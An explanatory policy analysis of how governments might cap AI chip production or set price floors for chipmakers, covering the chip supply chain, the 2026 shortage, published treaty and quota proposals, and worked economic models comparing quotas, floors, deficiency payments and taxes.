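# Supply caps and price floors for AI chips and computing power: feasibility and enforcement

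## AI chips, their makers and the two policy tools

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) of the American company Nvidia; Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) does the same work. These chips supply computing power, or compute, which can mean either the rate at which chips can do arithmetic or the total arithmetic they have done. To slow the growth of compute, a government could impose a supply cap, a legal limit on the number of AI chips, or the amount of computing power, that manufacturers may produce in a period. To protect manufacturers' income, a government could set a price floor, a minimum price that producers can count on regardless of the market price.

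To illustrate both tools, suppose ten farms in a valley sell a million eggs a year between them, and the council limits total sales to 800,000. That limit is a supply cap, and each farm's share of it, the right to sell 80,000 eggs, is its quota. The council also promises farmers at least 20 cents an egg, which is a price floor. To keep that promise, it can ban cheaper sales, buy unsold eggs at 20 cents, or let shops pay 15 cents and pay farmers the other five itself, which economists call a deficiency payment. The cap reduces the supply of eggs, while a high guaranteed price on its own gives farmers a reason to keep more hens.

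Governments have tried caps and floors on crops, on commodities such as tin and coffee, and on memory chips, but they appear to have tried neither on AI chips. A few published proposals include a cap on AI chip production. None appears to set a price floor, so most evidence about a floor has to come from those other markets.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designed the Blackwell processor, the generation before the Vera Rubin chips it began to ship in volume in 2026, but it owns no chip factory. Neither do AMD, Google or Amazon, the other large designers of AI chips. All four send their designs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips to order for other firms.

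At TSMC, a lithography machine projects the design, layer by layer, onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Between exposures, TSMC etches material away and deposits new material until the wafer carries many copies of the finished circuit. Saws then cut the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that can make chips with features this small, and TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of them, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

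Testing has become slow enough to limit the output of AI chips, because each chip occupies a test machine for longer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as its previous Hopper chips, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

The dies also need memory close by, because a processor this fast would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor. The three firms that make it in volume are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

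Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A Blackwell package holds two large processor dies and eight memory stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work), although Intel has an opening to compete, according to Mint. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even a die made at its Arizona factory has to cross the Pacific before it becomes part of a working AI chip.

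Server makers mount the finished units on boards and the boards in racks, which go to data centres. A data centre's size is often measured in H100-equivalents, a convenient unit for adding up different chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts.

A production cap is easier to imagine for AI chips than for a product with thousands of makers, because a handful of companies in a few countries control steps that nobody else can perform at scale. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list this concentration among the properties that make compute unusually easy to govern. The others are that people can detect large installations, keep physical chips from a user, and measure and report computing power. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these properties,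 since anyone who has a copy can make another. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and expect that governments could, in the worst case, halt new production altogether. But they consider only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that could easily defeat such a plan.

### New chips, existing chips and other kinds of limit

A production cap limits how many new chips are made but doesn't reduce the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips already made that still work. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. As an invented example, if the stock is 20 million and factories would add 10 million in the coming year, a cap that halves production would leave 25 million chips at the end of the year instead of 30 million, before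 retirements. That is still a quarter more than at the start. The stock shrinks only if production falls below the rate at which old chips leave service, so even a severe cap would usually slow the growth of compute rather than reduce it.

Several other policies limit compute without limiting chip production, and people often confuse them in public discussion. Export controls restrict who may buy chips. When the American government moved in early 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, it changed where chips could go but not how many TSMC could make. A limit on data-centre construction restricts new buildings and power connections, but manufacturers could keep making chips and buyers could install them in existing data centres. A limit on training runs restricts the computation in which a model learns from data. Regulators would measure that computation in FLOP (floating-point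 operations, or individual arithmetic steps) and forbid or license runs above a threshold. Developers could still buy unlimited chips and use them for smaller runs or for serving customers.

A production cap, by contrast, would not restrict how anyone uses existing chips, even for one enormous training run. This may be why only a minority of people who want binding international rules favor caps. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include a cap on chip production, while seven include a registry of chip locations.

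### The market in late 2026

Buyers want more AI chips than the factories can make. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103 per cent in a year, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods) was 74.8 per cent. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and factory capacity had reached $390 billion, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said at a news conference in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Mint reports that Wei joked at the groundbreaking for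 TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share with his customers, and that the head of AMD followed him on stage and asked for more.

It is harder to say which input limits production, and the limiting input has changed over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies, which do the arithmetic. This suggests that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. A chip designer short of logic wafers could in principle outbid a phone maker for them, but there were hardly any other buyers of packaging and HBM to outbid.

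Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, but the constraint seems to have shifted towards memory during 2026. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, an advisory newsletter by techsoda, cites estimates from the market research firm TrendForce that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20 per cent early in the year to about 10 per cent by its end. In July, however, Wei called packaging capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). Spending figures also suggest a shift towards memory. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, and Nvidia attributed the latest jump in its purchase commitments mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

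Memory makers have responded by devoting more of their factories to HBM, which competes for the same wafers as the ordinary memory (DRAM) in phones and laptops. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM could account for nearly 30 per cent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 per cent the year before. But newer generations of HBM yield less per wafer because they use larger dies with more metal layers. Samsung has no HBM4, the current generation, left to sell for 2027 and expects the shortage to last into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), a Russian report on the company's results. SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could persist through 2030.

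These are forecasts by sellers, who profit when customers believe in scarcity and sign early. Still, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won, about $62 billion. (CNews reports that its output is practically sold out until 2029, which is hard to reconcile with "more than half".) *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that new memory factories cost $15–20 billion and typically take several years to start up.

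The shortage of logic chips stems partly from TSMC's capital spending, which fell in 2023 and again in 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off. A new factory takes two to three years to build. Stratechery's early 2026 essay *TSMC Risk* calls the company a de facto brake on the whole AI industry. TSMC raised its spending to $41 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but Wei expected almost none of the 2026 money to add to supply that year and only a little to do so in 2027. He also said the sum made him nervous. Nearly all of a chip factory's costs are fixed before it sells anything, so a manufacturer that overbuilds still has to bear them without enough revenue to cover them.

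Memory and packaging capacity already limit how many AI chips the world can make, and this limit will relax as new factories open. Until then, a legal cap above that limit would change nothing, and neither would a price floor below today's prices. A surplus is a real possibility later. Ganglani notes that SK Hynix's shares stood in late October at less than half of their mid-year peak because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses both the present memory shortage and the risk of future overcapacity.

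### Why anyone would want less compute, and why others object

One argument for restricting compute is that it would probably slow the growth of AI capabilities, which have tended to rise fairly predictably as developers use more compute. Researchers would then have more time to learn how to make powerful systems safe before those systems exist. Sastry and colleagues list a change in the overall pace of AI progress among the possible effects of controlling compute, though they disagree with one another about whether it would be desirable. In an arms race, a company or state that would prefer to go slowly may hurry because it expects its rivals to hurry, and a limit that binds everyone would remove that reason. Some people care more about electricity, since ten million more H100-equivalents, at roughly a kilowatt each, would need about 10 gigawatts. This argument would apply equally to a harmless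 AI industry, and a limit on power use would address it more directly than a limit on chips.

Opponents of a cap argue that it would deprive customers of services they want, whether for medical research or office work. Cloud companies say that they can sell capacity as fast as they add it, and Stratechery estimates that the revenue lost to scarcity could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to governing compute, warn that clumsy controls could do economic harm and concentrate power. A cap could do both, since it makes existing chips more valuable to whoever already holds them. If only some countries limit chip production, the cap may only change who leads, and it gives other countries a reason to build their own supply chain. Better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same hardware, so a given cap would delay AI development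 less each year.

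## Who has proposed limiting chip production

People proposed limits on chip factories well before the current AI boom, but few have worked out the details. Most published versions take up a few paragraphs of a plan that is mainly about something else, such as a ban on very large training runs. They can be compared by four features: what the limit applies to, who sets it, what happens to violators, and what producers receive in return for making less. The proposals include a fair amount about penalties but very little about what producers would receive.

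### What each proposal would limit

In 2012 the pseudonymous writer Gwern published *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay about how governments might slow progress in computer hardware. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Gwern was thinking of brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer and would need enormous computing power. Anyone who considered brain emulation dangerous could delay it by regulating chip factories. A government could withhold subsidies from hardware research, regulate the research or oppose it outright. This would mainly limit how fast chips improve, and Gwern doesn't propose a maximum number of chips. The essay covers whether a slowdown could work, not whether it would be good.

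Gwern argues that regulated companies couldn't escape regulation by moving production to many small factories, because small factories couldn't compete. The cost of a leading factory rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to a projected $26 billion for one that TSMC was preparing in the mid-2010s, and such spending makes sense only at huge production volumes.

Gwern also offers some evidence that a temporary loss of capacity can do lasting damage. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck the hub of about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Backblaze, an online backup company, paid 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and didn't pay that little again until September 2013. Its cost per gigabyte had fallen 45 per cent in the two years to January 2011, but fell only 26 per cent in the two years to January 2017. The floods don't fully explain this slowdown, because hard-drive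 makers were also merging until only three remained, which probably weakened competition.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of a quota system in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to stop dangerous training runs, and one of the several tools they propose is a cap on the number of high-performance AI chips made worldwide. They suggest defining such chips by computing density, memory bandwidth or results on standard speed tests, but they don't give a number for the cap. Governments would adjust the quotas as demand, stockpiles, geopolitical conditions and their assessment of the risks changed.

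Most of the tools in that paper come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI has since written its own draft treaty, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents with a commentary. The two most detailed plans therefore come from overlapping groups of people and should not be counted as independent support for the idea.

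Article VI of the draft treaty would allow the treaty's governing council to limit total annual production of AI chips, but wouldn't require it to. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

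Scher and colleagues would set any annual limit high enough to replace ageing chips and allow a modest expansion for approved uses. If AI chips last five years, for example, replacing today's stock of about 20 million would take about four million a year. They worry about "breakout", in which a country stockpiles chips, leaves the treaty and trains a dangerous system before anyone can respond.

Limiting only the number of chips would leave a loophole, because replacing old chips with the same number of faster ones still adds computing power. To address this, Article VIII of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow the treaty organisation to control or prohibit research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, proposes a limit on how densely manufacturers pack transistors, but would not limit the number of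 chips that comply. His main reason is that dense chips run hot and encourage ever greater use of electricity.

Some people who want AI development to stop have proposed going well beyond a quota. In 2026 they called on governments to close the factories that make the most advanced chips, shut down their specialised suppliers and get rid of existing AI chips. They argue that consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. That seems optimistic, because many other products depend on the same factories.

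If the factories closed, governments wouldn't have to decide how many chips are safe, and Scher and colleagues think it might take a country a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to make chips. They still prefer to let production continue, because they believe monitoring can contain the danger and they value what the chips can do. Dismantling everything would also greatly increase the advantage a country could gain by secretly keeping 100,000 chips, because nobody else would have any.

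A narrower idea concerns the chips in ordinary consumer devices. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a secret project built from consumer hardware would need perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers, which no government could gather unnoticed. That might change if consumer production seemed likely to double, and AI Futures Project would then consider a cap with tradable permits, a redesign that makes consumer chips useless for AI training, or both.

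### Who would decide, and what would happen to violators

Gwern imagines a body with worldwide authority, like the UN Security Council, and penalties ranging from fines to military action. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on national governments instead. Each country or bloc would divide a quota among its own manufacturers, and an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers would coordinate the totals. Their examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They don't include China, even though it has its own chip industry and would have good reason to expand it if everyone else cut back.

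Under the proposed scheme, a chipmaker would need a licence to produce more than a set amount. A company that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could face fines or lose its licence. Governments could also cut it off from lithography machines, rare earths and design software, or exclude it from public contracts and regulated markets.

Some of these penalties would be hard to use. TSMC also makes phone chips, so a regulator that cut it off from essential equipment would hurt nearly everyone who buys electronics, and TSMC would know this. A large fine or a smaller quota the following year seems like a more believable threat.

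Scher and colleagues propose that an Executive Council set an annual limit. Its first two members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. Shutting an untracked factory would require much less agreement, because the treaty itself would require production to stop. Production could resume once the treaty's technical staff declared the tracking acceptable, but each council member could veto the staff's decisions. As the treaty is drafted, either country could apparently keep a factory closed this way. This would give China some power over TSMC's plants in Arizona and the United States some power over factories in China. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips in question, would have no seat at first. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

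Their penalties target governments more than companies. Members would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Each government would presumably have to punish its own chipmakers under national law. Those who want to dismantle the supply chain also hope for an agreement between the United States and China. They would consider monitoring former chip workers in case any tried to restart production in secret.

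A short forum post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, considers a 95 per cent fall in GPU production for a few years. It raises the possibility that the heads of the chip companies might agree to something like this without a regulator, against their own business interests. A commenter replied that this would mean asking Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that broke the agreement would benefit enormously. A legal cap removes that incentive only for companies within the law's reach.

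### Limiting where chips go, or how companies use them

Governments have more experience restricting who may buy chips than limiting how many are made. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which set no cap on sales to buyers in the United States and 18 allies. It capped sales to about 120 other countries at roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each for 2025 to 2027, although small orders didn't count and governments could negotiate a higher cap. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

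The rule capped sales to 120 countries but wouldn't have limited production, because manufacturers could still have sold any number of chips to the 18 allies or to American buyers. If all 120 countries had reached their caps, they would have bought about six million H100-equivalents in total. The main effect would have been to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

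Other people accept that AI development may need to slow down but would rather restrict how companies use their chips. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In response, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options, none of which limits chip output. One is to control how AI companies divide their compute. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, whose code and results it would have to publish. A company with a million AI chips could then use at most 50,000 of them to improve its models.

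The publication requirement discourages cheating, because a company that disguised ordinary development as safety research would give its results to competitors. Customers would keep their services and the company would keep most of its revenue, whereas a production cap would reduce the compute available for everything. But auditors would need extensive access inside every large AI company, and they would have to watch for tricks. For instance, a company could sell computing time to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy such data.

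A percentage limit also becomes looser as companies acquire more chips. Suppose a company now uses half its compute to develop new models and the law cuts that to 5 per cent. If its total compute doubles every year, its development compute will return to the original amount in a little over three years. The AI Futures Project would measure how capable the models are and adjust the percentages accordingly. Regulators would then have to keep tightening the rule just to maintain its effect, and 5 per cent leaves little room for further cuts.

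In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof makes a related proposal that combines a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for AI research and development, a progressive tax on research compute below that cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs. The tax would let companies continue the work they value most, while the cap makes total compute use more certain. Caps suit dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a loss of control over an AI system, and taxes suit harms that grow gradually.

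Felipecalerof opposes a freeze on building data centres because it would also hit everyday AI services and specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The same objection applies to a cap on chip production, but felipecalerof also makes what may be the best argument for one. If a government restricts training while factories keep making more and better chips, it becomes possible to build much stronger systems than the rules allow. This gap is called an overhang. As it grows, breaking the rules becomes cheaper and more rewarding, and progress will jump further if the government ever lifts them. A production cap would prevent part of this overhang.

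Felipecalerof still thinks stopping new factories would probably do too much economic damage. Which side is right seems to depend on how long the slowdown has to last. For a year or two, a limit on research compute would do less harm and might well be enough. Over ten years, the growing number of chips would make that limit harder and harder to enforce.

### What chipmakers would receive

None of these proposals offers chipmakers a guaranteed minimum price or a set payment for making fewer chips. Someone may have suggested a price floor for AI chips elsewhere.

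*Slowing Moore's Law* predicts that regulation of chip factories would probably amount to a "price floor" on processing power. Gwern uses the term to warn that computing would cost more, to the disadvantage of buyers in poorer countries and makers of simple devices. It doesn't refer to a guarantee for producers, so nobody would have to cover their losses if demand for chips collapsed.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but their discussion of compensation concerns existing chips. If the American government seized chips to move them into monitored data centres, the Constitution would require it to pay the owners.

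Advocates of dismantling the supply chain come closest to proposing payments to producers. They suggest that governments could buy out the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips from whoever holds them, perhaps well above the market price. A buyout differs from a price floor because it pays companies to leave the business rather than supporting those that stay. The buyback would be more like a floor, since nobody would sell a used chip for less than the government was offering. It would also give people a strong incentive to make more chips if any factory were still running.

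Al Ramiah and colleagues raise the possibility of payment only through a historical comparison with the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the American government paid farmers to grow less. They say governments could adapt a similar mix of incentives, licences and sanctions for chipmakers. But they also cite two models that treat producers differently. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs according to projected legitimate use, and drug companies receive no payment for staying within them. OPEC's members hold back oil partly for their own benefit, since doing so raises the price. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't choose among these arrangements, although the choice would matter a great deal to chipmakers.

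To turn the farm comparison into a policy, governments would have to decide whom to pay. A farmer grows a crop and sells it, but an AI chip's designer, manufacturer and memory supplier all lose income if the chip is never made. Governments would also need a baseline for measuring cuts. They can pay a farmer to plant fewer acres than last year, but chip production is growing so fast that last year's output may be far below what a company intended to make this year. If governments pay for chips that a company claims it would have made, every company has a reason to exaggerate its plans.

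Al Ramiah and colleagues also don't say how large the payments would be, how long they would last, which countries would fund them, or whether factories could use the idle capacity to make phone chips. They don't name a price, so it's unclear whether they mean a price floor or only a subsidy.

Fully compensating Nvidia for selling half as many chips at the same price would cost governments about $40 billion a quarter. At its latest gross margin, the company keeps roughly $80 billion of a quarter's data-centre sales after direct costs. Any compensation for TSMC or the memory makers would be extra.

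The farm act was also a response to farmers growing more than they could sell at a decent price, whereas AI companies face a shortage of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI companies' expansion in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production is now becoming the tightest one (CNAS, 2026). While the shortage lasts, chipmakers might not need much compensation for a cap, because scarcity would let them charge more for each chip they sold.

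## What a cap and a price floor do together

A supply cap takes effect when buyers want more chips than it allows, and a price floor takes effect when they want so few that the price would otherwise fall below the guaranteed level, so the two mostly operate at different times. An invented market shows how they interact. Quantities (Q) are in millions of chips a year and prices (P) are in thousands of dollars, so Q times P is in billions of dollars a year.

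Suppose buyers will take Q million chips at a price of P = 50 − 4Q thousand dollars each, so the price falls by $4,000 with each additional million chips sold. The marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more chip, is 10 + Q thousand dollars, so it starts at $10,000 and rises by $1,000 with each additional million. Competing producers keep making chips as long as the price exceeds the marginal cost. With no policy, they stop at 8 million chips, where both equal $18,000.

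### When buyers want more than the cap allows

Now suppose the government caps production at 5 million chips a year. Buyers bid the price up to $30,000, but the last chip costs $15,000 to make. The $15,000 gap is the scarcity rent, the extra profit per chip that the cap creates by limiting supply. It comes to $75 billion a year across all 5 million chips. A price floor of $22,000 would have no effect, because chips already sell for more.

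Buyers now spend $150 billion on 5 million chips, whereas they used to spend $144 billion on 8 million. Producers' profit before fixed costs rises from $32 billion to $87.5 billion. (The increase is less than $75 billion because part of the rent replaces profit they made before the cap.)

Producers can gain only so much this way. Alston and James (2002), in *The Incidence of Agricultural Policy*, show that each further cut in a quota brings producers less than the cut before, until output reaches the level that a monopolist would choose. Tightening the quota further hurts producers as well as buyers. In the example, that level is about 4.4 million chips, but producers would still earn more than without a cap until the cap fell to about 0.9 million, a cut of almost 90 per cent.

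This result depends on how easily buyers can do without the chips. If they could easily switch to something else, a cap of 5 million might raise the price only to $18,750, and producers would earn slightly less than with no cap. Nobody knows how far AI companies would cut their purchases if chip prices rose by half, but the present shortage suggests that they would pay a good deal more before buying less.

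### When demand falls

Suppose investors lose faith in AI and demand falls to P = 30 − 4Q. With no policy, producers would make 4 million chips and sell them for $14,000 each. At that price, the cap of 5 million no longer restricts production, but the price is below the floor of $22,000. If the floor holds, buyers want only 2 million chips. Producers would like to make 12 million, the quantity at which marginal cost reaches $22,000, but the cap limits them to 5 million. The outcome depends on how the government keeps its promise to maintain the floor.

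The government could simply ban sales below the floor price. Producers would then make the 2 million chips that buyers want at that price, and the government would pay nothing. Producers would earn $22 billion instead of $8 billion. A bare minimum price works much like a tighter cap, because the government could get the same result by lowering the cap to 2 million and letting buyers bid the price up. The main difficulty with a ban is that one more chip costs only $12,000 to make at this volume, so every producer would be tempted to offer a hidden discount, such as free networking equipment.

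Alternatively, the government could buy whatever producers can't sell at $22,000. It would pay $66 billion for 3 million chips and put them in storage. *Price Supports*, a textbook chapter, divides the waste from this kind of scheme into two parts. Buyers go without goods they value at more than the cost of production, a loss of $10 billion in the example. Producers also spend money making goods that nobody uses, here about $40 billion.

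The American government has had this problem with crops. Langley, Reinsel and colleagues report that supporting farm prices above the market level increased public stocks and the programme's cost. Storing chips would probably be worse than storing grain, since a chip loses much of its value when a faster one comes out. The government would also own 3 million working AI chips, which would worry anyone who supported the cap for fear of a sudden jump in computing power.

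With a deficiency payment, the government lets the price fall to $10,000, where buyers take all 5 million chips. It then pays producers the $12,000 difference between that price and the floor on each chip, or $60 billion in total. This puts a million more chips into use than if the government had no policy, so a programme meant to slow the growth of compute would be subsidising it. The problem would be much worse without the cap, because producers would want to make 12 million chips and buyers would take only 7.5 million even if they were free.

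Finally, the government could pay producers to leave some of their capacity idle. They would make 2 million chips, sell them for $22,000 each and receive about $25.5 billion for the profit they gave up on the other 3 million. This costs less than buying the surplus because the surplus chips are never made. The table compares these options, all with the cap of 5 million in force.

| Policy when demand is weak | Chips made (millions) | Chips put into use (millions) | Public cost ($bn) | Producers' profit before fixed costs ($bn) |
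| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No floor | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Ban on sales below $22,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Government buys and stores the surplus | 5 | 2 | 66 | 47.5 |
| Deficiency payment | 5 | 5 | 60 | 47.5 |
| Payment to idle capacity | 2 | 2 | 25.5 | 47.5 |

Agricultural economists have argued over such choices for decades. Alston and James trace much of the debate to a 1962 comparison of two ways to give farmers the same price. Under a quota, consumers pay for the farmers' gain through higher prices, while under a deficiency payment, taxpayers pay for it and consumers gain too. The quota causes a larger total economic loss if buyers respond to prices more strongly than producers do, and the reverse is true if producers respond more strongly.

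The cost of raising taxes also matters, because taxes discourage work and investment. Salhofer (1996), in *Efficient income redistribution for a small country using optimal combined instruments*, compared combinations of policies for Austrian bread grain. A quota with a deficiency payment was best if raising one schilling in tax cost society less than about 1.17 schillings. Above that, a quota with a floor price was better, because consumers paid more of the cost directly. Salhofer cites estimates of the cost of raising one schilling that range from 1.17 to 1.55.

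These calculations treat lower consumption as a loss, which is reasonable for bread. But people who want to cap AI chips think some chips do more harm than good. From their point of view, banning sales below a minimum price or paying producers to leave capacity idle looks better than it does in the farm literature, and a deficiency payment looks worse.

### New factories and powerful sellers

The example has assumed so far that nobody builds a new factory, but a guaranteed price gives companies a reason to build. Suppose a company expects chips to sell for $30,000 in good years and $14,000 in bad ones, each equally likely. The average is $22,000. If a new factory needs an average price of $24,000 to pay for itself, the company won't build it. A floor of $22,000 raises the price in bad years to $22,000 and the average to $26,000, so the company will build the factory.

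The extra chips would take a while to appear. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 that took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. *GATE* assumes that the supply of computing hardware responds only weakly to price over shorter periods. A floor could therefore look harmless for its first two years and then produce a large surplus.

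A binding cap weakens the incentive to build factories, since a company can't sell a new factory's output without a quota. But if the government bases quotas on capacity, companies may build factories just to get bigger quotas. Idle factories would also make the cap easier to break, and their owners would lobby to raise it.

*Costs of Agricultural Price Supports* (Wallace 1975) calls American farm policy "socially schizophrenic" because the government paid for research and cheap credit that raised output while also paying to hold output down. A government that subsidised chip factories for national security while capping chip production would similarly be working against itself.

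Wallace was writing during a food shortage, when market prices were above most support prices and the supports cost very little. He urged governments to abolish the supports while doing so was cheap, because he expected surpluses to return within a few years. AI chips are in a similar position in late 2026. A floor well below today's prices would seem to cost nothing, but the government would take on the cost of any future slump.

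The example also assumes producers compete, as Alston and James do throughout their chapter. A single seller facing the original demand would make only about 4.4 million chips and charge about $32,200 each, so a cap of 5 million would change nothing. Nvidia has rivals, and in 2026 it seems to be short of components rather than holding back output. Still, a regulator that assumes perfect competition could easily overestimate how much a cap would reduce production.

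A powerful seller could also drive up the cost of public purchases. When demand is weak, it could sell only 1 million chips to private buyers, at $26,000 each, and the other 4 million to the government at $22,000 each. It would take in $114 billion instead of $110 billion, while the government's bill would rise from $66 billion to $88 billion. If the government used deficiency payments instead, a seller could exploit them by reporting artificially low prices. Google, for example, could do this for AI chips that it transferred from one part of the company to another.

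### Why not use a tax?

A government that wants fewer chips could tax them instead of capping them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) mentions a tax on AI chips among several proposals for sharing the income from AI. A tax lowers what producers receive for each chip, while a price floor raises it. In the original example, a tax of $15,000 a chip limits output as much as a cap of 5 million. Buyers pay $30,000 a chip, producers keep $15,000 of that, and the government collects $75 billion in total.

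The tax and the cap have different results if the government misjudges demand. Suppose buyers value every chip $20,000 more than the government expected, so that demand is P = 70 − 4Q. With the tax, producers make 9 million chips. With the cap, they still make 5 million, though the price rises to $50,000. If buyers instead value every chip $20,000 less than expected, producers make 1 million chips with the tax and 4 million with the cap.

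Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways for a planner to control the output of a good without knowing exactly what it costs to produce. The planner can either set a price and let producers choose the quantity, or order a particular quantity. Weitzman worked out when each method does better. With perfect information, they would give the same result.

To apply his model to something harmful, Weitzman treats the absence of the harm as the good. For air pollution the good is clean air, and for AI chips it would be restraint, meaning chips that companies don't make. The cost of restraint is what buyers and producers lose, and the benefit is the reduction in danger. Weitzman's main result is an approximate formula:

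Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Δ is the advantage of controlling the price rather than the quantity. σ² is the variance of marginal cost, which represents the planner's uncertainty about it. C″ measures how quickly the marginal cost of restraint rises as restraint increases. B″ measures how quickly the marginal benefit of restraint changes, and is negative because each extra bit of restraint helps less than the last. Price control is better than quantity control if C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″, and worse if it is smaller.

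In the example, C″ is 5. With every further million chips that society gives up, the loss per chip grows by $5,000. A cap is therefore better than a tax if each extra million chips raises the danger per chip by more than $5,000. Suppose demand is equally likely to be $20,000 above or below the forecast. If every chip is equally dangerous, the tax is better by $40 billion a year. If the danger per chip rises by $10,000 with each extra million, the cap is better by $40 billion. (The formula assumes that producers make exactly the amount ordered, while a cap lets them make less in a slump.)

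Quantity controls work best when there is a threshold. One of Weitzman's examples is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Something similar might be true of AI if a certain amount of computing power made a catastrophe possible. But the danger would depend on the total installed stock of chips. A million extra chips adds only 5 per cent to a stock of 20 million, so the danger from each extra chip may not change much within a single year. This weakens the argument for a rigid annual cap, but not the argument for a limit on the total stock.

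Price control has another advantage when many producers have different costs, because those with the lowest costs automatically make more. This matters less for AI chips, because nearly all chip designers depend on TSMC and their costs tend to rise and fall together.

Weitzman also finds that the choice makes little difference when factories are at full capacity, since a change in price then has little effect on output. This probably counts against a moderate tax on AI chips in 2026, because a tax might have to take a large part of Nvidia's gross margin before the company sold fewer chips.

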